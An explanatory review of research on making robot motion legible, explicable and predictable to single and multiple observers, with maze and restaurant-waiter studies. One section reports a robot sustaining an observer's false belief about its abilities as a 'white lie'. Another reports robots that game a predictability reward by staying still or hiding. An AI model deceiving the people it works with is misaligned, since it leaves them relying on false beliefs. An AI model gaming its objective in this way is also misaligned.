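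Predictability doesn't quite fit the original OAMDP, where the observer guesses a type that never changes, because the next action changes from step to step. In their 2025 paper, Lepers and colleagues therefore replace the type with a target variable, which can be any function of the robot's latest step. The model covers legibility when the target is a hidden goal, explicability when a random type is added, and predictability when the target is the next action or state.

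Predicting the next state is different from predicting the next action. One of the 2024 mazes has two corridors with the same average travel time, but one has slippery cells where the robot may slide two cells instead of moving one. A robot planning for predictable actions has no preference between the corridors, since the right action is obvious in both. If it plans for predictable positions instead, it takes the corridor without slippery cells, even though the observer doesn't expect it to turn that way.

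Rewarding predictable positions can also keep a robot from pursuing its goal. In a two-state example from the same paper, one action leaves the robot where it is, and the other reaches the goal with probability 0.1. Even an observer who expects the robot to try for the goal should guess that it will be in the same place next, since that is 90% likely. If the robot keeps trying, the observer will guess wrong once, when the robot reaches the goal. The observer is always right if the robot never tries, so the best plan by this measure is to stay put forever.

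Lepers and colleagues prove that this can't happen with action predictability when the observer sees everything and the underlying task is well posed. It can happen in the 2025 paper, where the observer sees only a few cells. The robot goes into a hidden corner and chooses "down" forever, which the observer keeps guessing. Adding the ordinary cost of each move to the reward removes the problem in both cases.

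The 2024 paper also tested the step-by-step reward with people. Twenty participants watched three robots in seven mazes and pressed an arrow key to guess each move; the analysis included 19 of them. All three robots headed for a known goal. The first took shortest paths and chose at random between equally good moves. The second also took shortest paths, but broke ties using an order of preference that was fixed within each maze and could differ between mazes. The third used the predictability reward, which led it to choose corridors over rooms and to follow walls, and it took two extra steps in two of the mazes as a result.

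In the largest maze, which has many small rooms, participants made an average of 12.8 wrong guesses with the random robot, 10.1 with the fixed-preference robot and 2.3 with the predictable one. In the other six mazes, the averages add up to 19.3, 7.1 and 8.0. The predictable robot's whole advantage over the fixed-preference robot came from one maze, which the researchers had designed to make the preference hard to exploit. In the others, people quickly learned the fixed-preference robot's habits, and the observer model didn't allow for this learning. In these simpler mazes, consistency helped about as much as planning for predictability, and it required no extra steps.

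Participants also tended to make several wrong guesses in a row. Some said they had planned their guesses several moves ahead and couldn't correct them in time when the robot did something else. The reward treats every guess as a new decision, so it probably underestimates the effect of a single surprise.

*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics Through Entropy Rate Minimization* describes a way to make a robot's behaviour more regular without modelling an observer's guesses. The method combines the usual task reward with a penalty on the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty that each step adds to the robot's trajectory. The entropy rate measures how regular the robot is, so a robot with consistent but odd habits could score well and still confuse someone seeing it for the first time.

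### Conflicts for a single observer

In Miura and Zilberstein's maze with goals A and B, a robot rewarded only for legibility first detours south to show that it isn't going to B. The detour also makes the random type seem more likely, because it moves the robot away from both goals. A robot rewarded only for explicability makes steady progress towards its goal. A robot rewarded for both makes a smaller detour.

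In that maze, the ordinary best policy for reaching the goal was already the most explicable one, so explicability needed no special planning. This makes sense when the observer knows what the robot can do and expects it to be efficient. Explicability then mostly limits how far the robot will go to be legible.

Explicable behaviour may also reveal little about the robot's goal. The 2025 maze with a single visible row of cells has three possible goals. When the true goal is the left one, a robot rewarded for legibility crosses the row on the left, while one rewarded for explicability crosses in the middle, at a cell that lies on a sensible route to each of the three goals. The observer soon rules out random behaviour but learns little about where the robot is going.

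A similar conflict arises when a robot should show what it can do. Miura and Zilberstein describe a robot that stacks lettered blocks, watched by someone who doesn't know whether it can handle the oddly shaped block R. If the robot's only goal is to convince the observer that it can, it can keep picking up R to demonstrate it. Adding explicability gives the robot a reason to stop and continue its task.

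Predictability can conflict with explicability in a robot's opening moves. In the user test by Lepers and colleagues, participants often said that the predictable robot's first choice surprised them, especially in the largest maze, where it set off on a longer route. They still guessed its moves in that maze far better than those of the other robots. However, the questionnaires found no significant difference in how surprising people found the three robots. Eleven participants ranked the predictable robot easiest to anticipate, compared with seven for the fixed-preference robot.

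All of these properties can also conflict with the task. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* notes that a robot can raise its legibility arbitrarily by accepting a less efficient plan, so it almost always needs to balance legibility against efficiency. A weighted sum of rewards, like the earlier one with *λ*, is easy to compute from the shared belief, but the belief doesn't determine the weights. Whether an early hint about the goal is worth a moment of confusion depends on what the observer will do with the information.

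### When explicable behaviour confirms a mistake

Explicable planning is most useful when the observer is wrong about the robot. If the observer's candidate models include the robot's actual one, the robot can usually follow its own best plan. Otherwise, the robot can be explicable by acting as if one of the observer's mistaken models were true, which gives the observer more reason to believe that model.

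The diner doesn't know that the waiter's arm sticks out. Suppose the waiter can just manage the direct route by creeping along with its arm pulled in. The diner sees what they expected and goes on believing that the gap between the chairs is wide enough. They then have no reason to move their chair next time, when the waiter is carrying a wider tray.

Sreedharan and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They measure deception by how little the observer believes in the robot's actual model. By that measure, explicable behaviour of this kind is as deceptive as possible, because the observer gives that model zero probability. They reply that one can regard such behaviour as a white lie, since it is meant to ease the interaction, without malice. They also suggest a stricter version, which they call a lie by omission, in which the robot considers only plans that are optimal in its own model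 and picks the one closest to what the observer expects. The waiter would then choose between its best routes around the back of the room, and might take the one that starts out towards the table.

The stricter version limits what the robot does to support the false belief but leaves the belief in place. It also gives up some explicability, because there may be no good plan that looks sensible to the observer. The reply about intentions is stronger when the encounter is brief and the mistake has no consequences than when a diner will later rely on what they think the robot can do. Sreedharan and colleagues are less sure about the practice in the preface to their later book, where they write that it is unclear whether we want AI agents to tell white lies.

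The robot can instead correct the belief. The book distinguishes behaviour that follows the observer's picture of the robot from behaviour that changes it, and a robot can alternate between the two. If the waiter first tells the diner about its arm, the detour around the back becomes explicable and the diner learns something true. Explaining takes time, which may not be worthwhile for a diner the robot will meet only once but may be for a regular customer. The 2021 paper mentions a hypothesis that people are less surprised when they see similar inexplicable behaviour again, partly because they have found a new explanation for it. If so, the detour would become less confusing with each visit, while a waiter that relied on the white lie would have to keep squeezing through the gap.

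## Observers who see different parts of the behaviour

Most of the models described so far assume that the observer sees every step the robot takes. But in the restaurant, the diner in seat A saw only a quarter of the approach that Taylor and colleagues computed for an all-seeing observer. To plan for this diner, the robot waiter has to work out what people conclude from a few glimpses, and what they conclude when they look up and don't see the robot.

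In 2025, Lepers and colleagues introduced a general model called the PO-OAMDP, an observer-aware MDP in which the observer sees only part of what happens.

### Glimpses and gaps

A PO-OAMDP adds a set of possible observations and an observation function *O* to the OAMDP. The value *O*(*a*, *s′*, *o*) is the probability that the observer receives observation *o* when action *a* takes the robot to state *s′*. For the diner in seat A, the observation could be the waiter's floor tile when the waiter is in front of them, and "nothing" when it is behind them. The function *B* now takes only the list of observations, instead of the robot's whole history as in the OAMDP.

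The diner may not know where the waiter is, so their belief has to cover its position as well as its goal. Lepers and colleagues therefore make the goal part of the state, and the observer holds a probability for each combination, such as "behind the pillar and bound for the lower table". After each step, the observer works out where a robot in each of these states could have gone next, using the softmax action probabilities *π* from the single-observer model. They then weight each new state by how well it fits what they have just seen:

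new belief in *s′* ∝ Σₐ *O*(*a*, *s′*, *o*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) × *π*(*a* | *s*) × *b*(*s*)

The symbol ∝ means the results still must be rescaled to add up to 1. Statisticians call this procedure filtering. To find the probability of a goal, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the states that include it.

The robot has to track the whole belief, because the goal probabilities alone don't determine the next update. Two diners may both be undecided between the tables, while one thinks the waiter is still in the kitchen and the other thinks it is behind the pillar. If the waiter appears beside the pillar, they may draw different conclusions about its goal.

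With this update, seeing nothing is also evidence. Suppose an undecided diner can see one aisle. They expect a waiter bound for the lower table to be in it by now with probability 0.8, and one bound for the upper table with probability 0.2. The diner's new belief in the lower table depends on what they see and on how reliably they notice the waiter when it is there:

| | Always notices | Notices half the time |
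|---|---|---|
| Sees the waiter | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sees nothing | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A sighting is equally informative in both columns. An empty aisle means less to the inattentive diner, who may simply have missed the waiter.

A robot can change an observer's beliefs by staying out of view. In one small maze, Lepers and colleagues had a robot avoid a visible cell that it would probably have entered if it were heading for the middle goal. The observer saw nothing, but their belief that the robot was heading there fell. Absence can also make a robot more explicable. In another run, the robot appeared in a visible row and then disappeared from view. A robot acting at random would have had a 50% chance of being visible at that moment, so the observer's belief that the robot was acting at random fell.

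### What the observer is guessing

The target variable can represent the robot's goal, its next action, a goal that changes partway through the task, or a fact about the surroundings. In an example from Lepers and colleagues, an observer wants to know which doors in an office are locked but can't see the doors. If the robot takes a short route, it reappears at a place it could have reached through one door. If it takes a longer hidden route and reappears somewhere else, the observer can infer that two doors are open. In a second example, the observer expects a security robot to approach intruders, so the robot can reveal an intruder's position by staying in the observer's view as it approaches.

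The original OAMDP, with Bayesian updating, is a special case of this model. To convert it, Lepers and colleagues let each observation reveal the full state and add a type for the robot's actual type, to which the observer gives zero probability. The observer never considers this type because they don't suspect that the robot is acting with an audience in mind.

### Knowing what the observer saw

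Lepers and colleagues consider it realistic for the robot to know what the observer saw mainly when the robot's position fully determines what the observer sees. For example, if a diner sees a robot waiter whenever it is in the aisle, the robot can work out what the diner has seen from its own positions and a floor plan.

The assumption is much harder to meet when the diner sometimes fails to notice the robot waiter. The robot then has to find out after each step whether the diner saw it, for example by tracking their eyes. Otherwise it has to allow for every possible sequence of sightings, and the number of sequences can double with each step it takes in the diner's view.

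### The maze results

Lepers and colleagues tested the model in simulated mazes, without human participants. The robot moves up, down, left or right and loses 0.01 points per move, or 1 point if it hits a wall. The observer knows where the robot starts, and afterwards sees it only in certain cells and when it reaches its goal. For legibility, the robot also loses points at each step for the observer's remaining doubt.

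The researchers compared the observer-aware robot with two others. One follows an ordinary optimal policy and ignores the observer. The other follows the softmax policy that the observer assumes, so it occasionally makes poor moves. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Test | Observer-aware | Ordinary optimum | Observer's assumed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | −3.59 | −4.12 | −6.76 |
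| Legibility, middle goal | −3.10 | −3.56 | −7.59 |
| Legibility, 50% of sightings | −3.02 | −3.26 | −4.32 |
| Explicability | −1.05 | −1.51 | −3.09 |
| Predictable actions | −1.61 | −3.41 | −6.30 |
| Predictable positions | −2.46 | −8.40 | −10.99 |

The ordinary optimum is a more useful comparison than the softmax robot, which wanders. Every extra step adds another penalty for doubt, so part of the softmax robot's poor score comes from its longer route. Compared with the ordinary optimum, observer-aware planning reduced the total penalty by about 13% for both the left and the middle goal. The 50% test used a different maze, so its scores can't be compared directly with those two.

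The gains in predictability were much larger. That maze consists mostly of hidden corridors, and the observer can see only two cells besides the goal. The robot passes through one of these cells early, even though it then has to cross an open room where its moves are harder to guess. After seeing the robot there, the observer knows which way it has gone and can better guess many of its later moves.

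In the left-goal test, the robot repeatedly returns to the leftmost cell of the visible row. The observer's belief in the left goal rises when the robot appears in that cell. It also rises when the robot disappears from it, because a robot heading for another goal might instead have moved along the row and appeared in the next cell.

These return trips are worthwhile because the rest of the route is long and hidden. As an invented example, suppose the observer's doubt adds a penalty of 0.4 points per step and the goal is eight steps away, for a total of 3.2. If a two-step return trip adds 0.8 and halves the doubt, the total falls to 0.8 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.4. With the goal only two steps away, the same trip would raise the total from 0.8 to 1.2. The published results follow the same pattern. In a smaller maze with the goal close to the visible row, the robot makes no return trips.

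In the third legibility test, the robot can take two routes to a goal on the left. If the observer always sees the robot in visible cells, the robot takes the shorter route, where one sighting is enough. If the observer sees it in those cells only half the time, the robot takes a longer route with more of them. One visible cell gives a 50% chance of at least one sighting, while three give 87.5%. The robot could also wait on the shorter route until the observer noticed it, but that would take time too. The observer expects the longer route less, and their belief changes more gradually along it.

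### One plan, different traces

When there are several observers, each needs their own observation function. Kulkarni and colleagues represent this function as a sensor model, which assigns a symbol to every pair of an action and the state it leads to. Several pairs can share a symbol, and one symbol can mean that the observer noticed nothing. The same plan therefore produces a different sequence of symbols for each observer, so each observer rules out different possibilities.

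In the paper's example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages. Two of the four are at factory A and the other two are at factory B. Two observers watch the truck load, and both start with six possible pairs. The first can look up barcodes that show which factory a package came from, while the second can't tell the packages apart. If the truck loads both packages from A, the first observer knows exactly which pair it has. If it loads one from each factory, the first observer is left with four possible pairs. The second observer still has six in either case.

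Both people saw the same loading, so observers can differ even when they sit side by side. For example, only one of two diners may know what the coloured light on the waiter's tray means. Moving the waiter into the other diner's view won't help that diner understand the light.

The list with one belief per observer can handle these differences, because the robot can update each belief with that person's observation. But the shortcut of calculating everyone's belief from one person's no longer works. When the waiter turns in front of seat E, the likelihood ratio may be 4 for the diner there, while it is 1 for the diner in seat A, who sees nothing and expected to see nothing.

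### From a viewpoint to a field of view

*Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) dealt with a simpler version of this problem for robot arms. It considers a person who looks at the arm from one side and so has trouble judging depth. The method projects the arm's path onto the flat image this person sees, then measures the path's efficiency in that image.

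Suppose the arm is reaching for the farther of two bottles. From above, a curve to the right makes the goal clear, but this curve is barely visible from the side. The farther bottle appears higher in the side view, so the planner makes the arm curve upwards instead. The new path is equally efficient and clearer from the side, but less clear to someone who sees the whole scene.

They also modelled a robot that disappears behind an obstacle. While the robot is hidden, the observer uses filtering to estimate where it might be, as in the PO-OAMDP. When it comes out, the observer's belief depends on where it emerged and what it does next, not on the route it took while hidden. Exaggerated movement behind the obstacle is therefore wasted, so the planner sends the robot through the hidden part in a straight line, which leaves more room for exaggeration where the observer can see it.

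Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this with a moving point whose path was partly hidden by an obstacle, except for a small window. They compared a path that went past the window with one that was planned for an all-seeing observer and missed the window. Among 94 people, the path past the window scored higher on a measure that combined correct guesses with confidence (*p* = 0.01). The two groups differed most while the point was behind the obstacle, and hardly at all once it had come out. In a separate test with a simulated robot arm, people guessed the goal correctly 44% of the time when the motion suited their viewpoint, and 20% of the time otherwise. The researchers suggested that the robot could also use its head and torso.

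### Weighting a path by what a diner can see

A restaurant is a harder case because a diner may miss most of the robot's path. The usual legibility score averages the observer's belief in the true goal over the whole path, giving early moments more weight so that the robot reveals its goal soon. In a large room, the early part of the path is also the farthest from the diner and often out of sight. In the 2021 workshop paper *Wait Wait, Nonverbally Tell Me*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni therefore weighted moments by visibility instead of earliness. They also tried combining the weights of several diners.

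In the 2022 version by Taylor and colleagues, the weight depends on the angle between the direction the diner is facing and the direction of the robot:

*V* = max(1 − angle / 60°, 0)

The 60 degrees are half of the assumed 120-degree field of view. A robot straight ahead has a weight of 1, one that is 45 degrees to the side has 0.25, and one beyond 60 degrees has 0. For a path that lasts *T* seconds, observer-aware legibility is then:

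*L* = (1/*T*) ∫ *P*(true goal | current position) × *V*(current position) d*t*

The integral adds up the diner's belief in the true goal over time, weighting each moment by its visibility. Because the formula divides by the length of the whole path, time out of view lowers the score. Suppose one ten-second path spends two seconds in view with a belief of 0.9, and another spends six seconds in view with a belief of 0.7. If the visibility is 0.5 in both cases, the scores are 0.09 and 0.21, so the second path scores higher. If the formula averaged only over the time in view, the first path would score higher, even though the diner sees much less of it.

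Keeping a robot in view for longer doesn't always make its goal much clearer. In an example from Yammanuru and colleagues, one observer can see only part of an open space. The path that would be most legible to an observer who sees everything largely misses this part and scores 0.333, while a straight line passes through it and scores 0.440. Their planner keeps the robot in view for longer but scores only 0.452, because staying in the visible area also takes the robot towards the wrong goals.

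### Why only the current position counts

Taylor and colleagues also changed how the diner infers the goal. The older model used the whole path so far, so a planner could score well for a clear early curve made behind the diner, who couldn't see it. Taylor and colleagues assume only that the diner knows the robot's starting point, its current position and where the tables are.

The model asks how much of a detour the current position would be on the way to each table. Let *C*(*X*, *Y*) be the cost of the shortest path from *X* to *Y*. For a robot that started at *S* and is now at *Q*, the probability of table *G* is proportional to:

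exp(−*C*(*S*, *Q*) − *C*(*Q*, *G*)) / exp(−*C*(*S*, *G*))

If going through *Q* adds 0.5 to the cost of reaching the lower table and 1.5 to the cost of reaching the upper one, the diner gives the lower table a probability of about 0.73.

This makes planning easier because the score of each position no longer depends on how the robot got there, so standard route-finding methods work. But the simplification also discards what the diner saw earlier. A diner who watched the robot move towards the lower table and come back gets the same belief as one who has just looked up. The diner also can't infer anything from an empty aisle, since the model ignores moments when the robot is out of view. A PO-OAMDP can represent both effects, but it requires tracking a belief over every possible position and goal.

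### The restaurant study

Taylor and colleagues tested their formula in the simulated restaurant with five seats. For each of the two tables, they generated many possible paths and selected the best one for each seat, plus a baseline for an all-seeing observer. They filmed these 12 paths from each seat, and each of the 300 participants watched all 60 clips in random order. A clip played only while the participant held the slider, so the researchers had a continuous record of the participant's guesses.

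They computed three measures from the slider, treating the 5% on either side of its midpoint as "unsure":

- The envelope of readiness is the last unbroken stretch of the path during which the participant favours the correct table, as a percentage of the path.
- Clarity is the participant's average confidence in the correct table over the whole path.
- A moment of confusion occurs each time the participant returns to "unsure" after having left it.

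Suppose a diner favours the correct table from 40% to 60% of the way through the robot's trip, wavers, and then favours it again from 70% until the end. The envelope of readiness is 30%, and there is one moment of confusion. The envelope is measured back from the robot's arrival, so an early correct guess doesn't count if the diner later abandons it.

The personalised paths increased the time in view for most seats that had a poor view of the baseline:

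| Seat | Upper table, baseline | Upper table, own path | Lower table, baseline | Lower table, own path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 44% | 25% | 43% |
| B | 43% | 50% | 29% | 50% |
| C | 68% | 66% | 32% | 59% |
| D | 100% | 100% | 41% | 100% |
| E | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Personalising the path improved readiness and clarity for seats A and B, and for seat C when the robot was going to the lower table. Seat C already had a good view when the robot was going to the upper table, and its personalised path there was less clear than the baseline. Seats D and E did not benefit from their personalised paths to the lower table. Averaged over all five seats, personalising the path had no reliable effect on clarity for either table, and it affected readiness only for the upper one.

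The result for seat D is surprising because its time in view rose from 41% to 100%. The researchers note that this diner could see the start of the baseline path. The diner may have learned enough from those early glimpses that the additional time in view added little.

The formula may explain the lack of improvement for seat E. It rewards the robot both for moving away from the midline between the tables and for staying in the centre of the diner's view. For seat E, these aims agree when the robot is going to the upper table but conflict when it is going to the lower one, so the path to the lower table is less exaggerated. Taylor and colleagues suggest that for diners who can see almost everything, it might be better to treat the robot as either visible or not visible. But the robot might then turn abruptly as it comes into view.

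### More informed and more confused

On the way to the lower table, three of the personalised paths caused more moments of confusion than the baseline. The average rose from 0.34 to 0.59 in seat A, from 0.38 to 0.81 in seat B and from 0.18 to 0.31 in seat E. Readiness and clarity nevertheless improved in seats A and B.

Taylor and colleagues attribute this to sharp turns. In seat A, many moments of confusion came just after the robot turned, while the formula still gave the correct table a high probability. The robot was closer to that table the whole time, but participants may have thought from its heading that it would pass them. Sudden changes of direction were also the most common complaint about the robot's motion, with 89 comments. When the researchers asked participants how they would make their own path clear if they were the server, 156 comments mentioned eye contact or gaze and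 88 mentioned a direct path. The researchers propose basing the inference on the robot's heading instead of on path costs.

The measure may also account for some of the increase. A diner who sees nothing until late may stay unsure for most of the path, and can return to "unsure" only after leaving it. A diner who sees more of the path has more chances to form an opinion and then doubt it.

In her later thesis, *Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation*, Taylor (2024) reports that later moments in a path affected understanding more than earlier ones.

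### Neighbours with unequal views

A path made for one diner is also visible to the people beside them. Taylor and colleagues compared the two neighbours of seats B, C and D to see whether distance from the targeted seat predicts how well a neighbour understands the path. Both neighbours sit equally far from the target, but the one on the right was consistently ready earlier and more confident in the correct table (*p* < .001 for both measures and both tables).

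This is probably because the right-hand neighbour sees more of the side the robot comes from. For example, on the path made for seat C that leads to the upper table, the robot is in view 51% of the time from seat B and 100% from seat D.

The time in view may also help explain why aiming a path at another seat mattered more for the upper table than for the lower one. The diner in seat A sees 43% or 44% of each of the lower-table paths made for seats A, B and C, so those three paths are nearly interchangeable from there. The same diner sees 44% of the upper-table path made for seat A but only 25% of the one made for seat D.

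Each participant watched from every seat, so they may have learned things about the robot's routes that a real diner in seat A would never see. They also had nothing to do except watch the robot.

### In view but not watching

People may not be paying attention to what is in their field of view. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a study of people who meet a robot in a hallway, points out that earlier work on legible motion assumed fully attentive observers. In stations and airports, many people are texting, talking on the phone or carrying things. The geometric weight would treat a diner who faces the waiter while reading the menu as fully informed, whereas a PO-OAMDP could give them a lower probability of noticing the robot.

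The robot may also not know how wide a person's view is. Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *In View or Out of View?*, let a robot infer this from what the person does. It considers several possible viewing angles and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each action the person takes. In a shared kitchen, for example, someone who goes looking for an onion that is already on the counter probably hasn't seen it. The robot then acts to stay in or out of view, whichever its designer has chosen.

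Fu and colleagues tested this with 12 people in two simulated tasks, using masks to restrict what they could see. In a cooking game, participants completed an average of 11.75 subtasks with a robot that stayed in view, compared with 3.17 with a robot that ignored their view. Part of this difference comes from the game's rules, which let participants choose to look for an item only after they had seen the robot carrying it. In a driving game, collisions were slightly less frequent when the other cars stayed out of view (1.17 per session) than when they stayed in view (1.42). The cars often left the driver's view by speeding up, which also cleared the road, so the difference in collisions is weak evidence about the value of information.

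The method needs a person who is acting on the task. A seated diner gives the robot waiter far less evidence, because they may do nothing until the food arrives, whether or not they have seen the robot coming.

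## Combining several observers into one objective

A single approach by the robot waiter can give five diners five different beliefs, so the robot needs a rule for choosing a plan based on all five beliefs.

### Average, worst case and minimum level

With an average objective, the planner chooses the plan with the highest weighted mean of the observers' scores. With a worst-case objective, it chooses the plan whose lowest observer score is highest. With a threshold objective, it discards every plan in which any observer's score falls below the minimum set for that observer, then uses another criterion, such as the average score or the route length, to choose among the remaining plans.

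As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two diners sit at the table the waiter is heading for, and the waiter can take one of three actions. The table gives each diner's belief in the true goal afterwards:

| Action | First diner | Second diner | Equal-weight average | Lowest belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.4 |

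With equal weights, a scores higher than b, even though it leaves the second diner thinking the food is probably going elsewhere. Under the worst-case objective, b is best. Requiring a minimum of 0.5 for each diner also rules out every action except b. A minimum of 0.4 rules out no actions. At 0.7, no action qualifies, so the robot needs a fallback.

The choice of action also depends on the weights. If the first diner has weight *w* and the second has 1 − *w*, the average for a is 0.4 + 0.5*w*, while b always scores 0.6, so a beats b when *w* is above 0.4. By the same calculation, c beats b when *w* is below 0.6. If all three actions are available, b therefore never has the highest average, whatever the weights.

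A designer who thinks b is the fairest action therefore can't make the robot choose it by adjusting the weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that, in general, a weighted sum can select only plans on the convex hull. If we plot each action as a point, with one diner's belief on each axis, b lies below the line from a to c. If b instead gave both diners a belief of 0.7, it would lie above the line and be the best action for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6.

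The worst-case objective has a different weakness because it ignores everyone except the lowest-scoring observer. Suppose a fourth action gave the diners beliefs of 0.6 and 0.8. It would tie with b, although it is better for the second diner and no worse for the first. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan raises one observer's score without lowering another's, so b would not be Pareto optimal if this fourth action were available. The average objective always selects a Pareto optimal plan if every weight is above zero, but the worst-case objective may need a tie-breaking rule to do so. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares the same two objectives for a robot with several possible models of the world, where each model corresponds to a diner in this example.

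The suitable objective depends on what the diners will do with their beliefs. If they clear a space on the table only once they are at least 80% sure the food is coming, then a gets one of them ready and b, though fairer, gets neither ready. If they only need to think it more likely than not, for instance to stay seated instead of going to look for the waiter, then b works for both diners and a works for only one.

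### Tossing a coin

The robot could also toss a coin to choose between a and c. Each diner's expected belief is then 0.65, the average of 0.9 and 0.4, which is higher than either diner's belief under b. But either way, one diner ends up at 0.4.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of evaluating such a plan. We can average each diner's results over many trips and then apply the objective, or apply the objective to each trip and then average. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but it does for the worst case. If we average first, the coin toss scores 0.65, the lower of the two average beliefs, and beats b. If we apply the objective first, it scores 0.4, the average of the lower beliefs, and loses to b.

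*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) recommends averaging first when a plan will run many times and the average result is what matters. This would suit two regulars who eat together every evening. The waiter could alternate between a and c to get the same averages without relying on chance. But regulars would get used to the robot's habits, which the example ignores by keeping their beliefs fixed. Two visitors who come only once have no later trips to make up for a bad one, so b is better if the aim is to leave nobody badly informed.

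Mertens and colleagues also consider applying the objective at every step, which makes the worst case much stricter. Suppose the waiter spends the first half of its trip in front of one diner and the second half in front of the other. Each diner sees half the trip, but at every moment one of them sees nothing, so a step-by-step worst-case score is zero throughout.

A weighted sum is easy to plan with because it can serve as an ordinary reward at each step. To maximize the lowest total among the observers over a whole trip, the robot must also track each observer's running total.

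### Adding up what diners see

In their 2021 workshop paper, Taylor and colleagues proposed formulas for two customers at the same table. One has their back to the robot's approach, while the other can watch all of it. They considered two ways to combine the customers' visibility weights at each moment of the path:

- Sum: add the two visibilities.
- Minimum: use the lower of the two.

Suppose the well-placed customer's visibility is 0.9 and the other's is 0 at one point on the path, while both have 0.4 at another. The sum is higher at the first point (0.9 versus 0.8), but the minimum is higher at the second (0.4 versus 0). Taylor and colleagues considered the sum insufficient because they wanted both customers to be ready for as long as possible, and a long stretch visible to one customer could outweigh a shorter stretch visible to both.

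The minimum becomes more restrictive with each additional customer, because the area that everyone can see shrinks. If most people have similar views and one person has a poor one, the poor view determines the result. The formula also applies the worst case at each moment, so it doesn't reward a path that passes in front of one customer and then another.

Both formulas combine only what the customers see. They use a single calculation for the belief in the goal, so they can't represent two people who watch the same turn and draw different conclusions. Taylor and colleagues planned to test a path designed for both customers, but their 2022 restaurant study didn't include one.

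### Pouring water for three people

An earlier experiment showed that motion designed to be legible doesn't necessarily help a group. In *“Me and You Together” Movement Impact in Multi-user Collaboration Tasks*, Faria, Silva and colleagues (2017) had a two-armed Baxter robot pour water for 33 people in groups of three. Each participant held a cup and had to work out whom the robot was about to serve. They then cooperated with the robot or moved their cup out of the way.

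The robot used three kinds of motion. Predictable motion went straight to the cup, while legible motion took a wider curve away from the other cups. Hybrid motion chose between the two by simple rules. Under these rules, the robot reached directly if other cups closely surrounded the target or stood on the side its arm was coming from, or if only one cup was left. It took a wide curve if it could approach from a side with no other cups. In preliminary tests, people had found wide curves more confusing than direct reaches when the cups were less than 50 cm apart.

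| Motion | Median time to realize "it's serving me" | Median time to realize "it's serving someone else" | Movements that led to a wrong serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 2.63 s | 2.66 s | 6 of 33 |
| Legible | 3.00 s | 1.59 s | 1 of 33 |
| Hybrid | 1.70 s | 1.11 s | 0 of 33 |

People understood hybrid motion significantly faster than predictable or legible motion, whether or not the robot was serving them. Predictable and legible motion did not differ reliably on either measure of time, and the differences in errors were not significant. Participants rated hybrid motion as more legible but showed no clear preference for it. When asked which motion was least confusing, 9 chose predictable, 13 legible and 11 hybrid. Ratings of the robot's predictability and intelligence did not differ significantly.

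The hybrid rules concern the arrangement of the cups and do not model what each person sees or believes. In his doctoral thesis, *Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions*, Faria (2023) later interpreted the experiment as a sign that legible motion is more informative to the person being served than to the others. The medians differ in the opposite direction, but neither difference was reliable, so the data give little support to either reading. Some participants also complained that, from where they stood, the robot had seemed to be coming to them when it wasn't. These complaints led to a method that takes each person's viewpoint into account.

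### Multi-user legibility

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2021), in *Understanding Robots*, proposed multi-user legibility, which scores a path by the average of its legibility to each person. For *N* people:

group legibility = (1/*N*) × (*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ)

Each *L* comes from the viewpoint method of Nikolaidis and colleagues, which measures a path's legibility in the flat image that one person sees. The planner starts with a path and improves it in rounds. In each round, it works out how small changes to the path would affect legibility in each person's image, converts these effects to room coordinates, averages them and adjusts the path. If two people sit on opposite sides of the table and need opposite changes, the changes partly cancel out.

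Faria weights all observers equally because the robot doesn't know in advance which viewpoints are informative, and unequal weights might favour a poor one. He also argues that equal weights guarantee that the movement stays in everyone's view, but the formula alone doesn't ensure this, because an average can rise while one person's score falls.

He first tested the method in simulation, with three observers and three objects on a table. For each of 12 combinations of layout and target object, the planner computed one path for the group and one for each observer. The group path had higher average legibility than the individual path in 25 of the 36 comparisons. Several individual paths also left another observer's field of view, while the group paths did not.

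The other 11 comparisons are puzzling because the group planner was trying to maximize the same average that Faria used for the comparison. Faria suggests that one observer had an especially good view, which the average then diluted. But if an individual path scored higher on that average, the group planner had missed a better path, assuming that the group and individual planners could choose from the same paths. A method that improves a path in small steps can easily get stuck on a worse one. The group planner could avoid these losses by also scoring the individual paths and keeping whichever path is best for the group.

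He then ran an online study in which 315 participants watched a simulated robot reach for a soda can, a rubber duck or a telephone, with one observer across the table from the robot and one on each side. The study compared group paths with individual paths, and each participant saw only one kind. For each of three movements, participants watched clips of 6, 12 and 18 seconds, and after each clip they named the object and rated their confidence. After all three movements, they rated how clear the motion had been.

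| Measure | Group paths | Individual paths | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearness rating | 7.34 | 6.46 | 0.006 |
| Average time to a correct answer | 10.2 s | 11.3 s | 0.037 |
| Confidence, out of 10 | 6.05 | 5.16 | < 0.001 |
| Needed only the 6-second clip | 79.6% | 68.5% | 0.004 |

All of these differences favour the group paths. The times are coarse because participants could answer only after 6, 12 or 18 seconds, and a wrong answer counted as the full length. The percentages in the last row exclude wrong answers. Some participants who saw individual paths thought that the robot had passed the right object or suddenly changed direction. A few even thought that clips of the same movement showed different movements.

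The results support planning for the group over planning for one of its members, but they provide less evidence about whether averaging is a good way to combine observers. Faria pooled the three individual paths into one comparison group to keep an especially good or bad viewpoint from distorting the result, and reported the group paths' results across all viewpoints together. So the averages don't show whether the person with the worst view understood the robot better or whether the improvement came from people who could already see well. The study also had no worst-case path for comparison.

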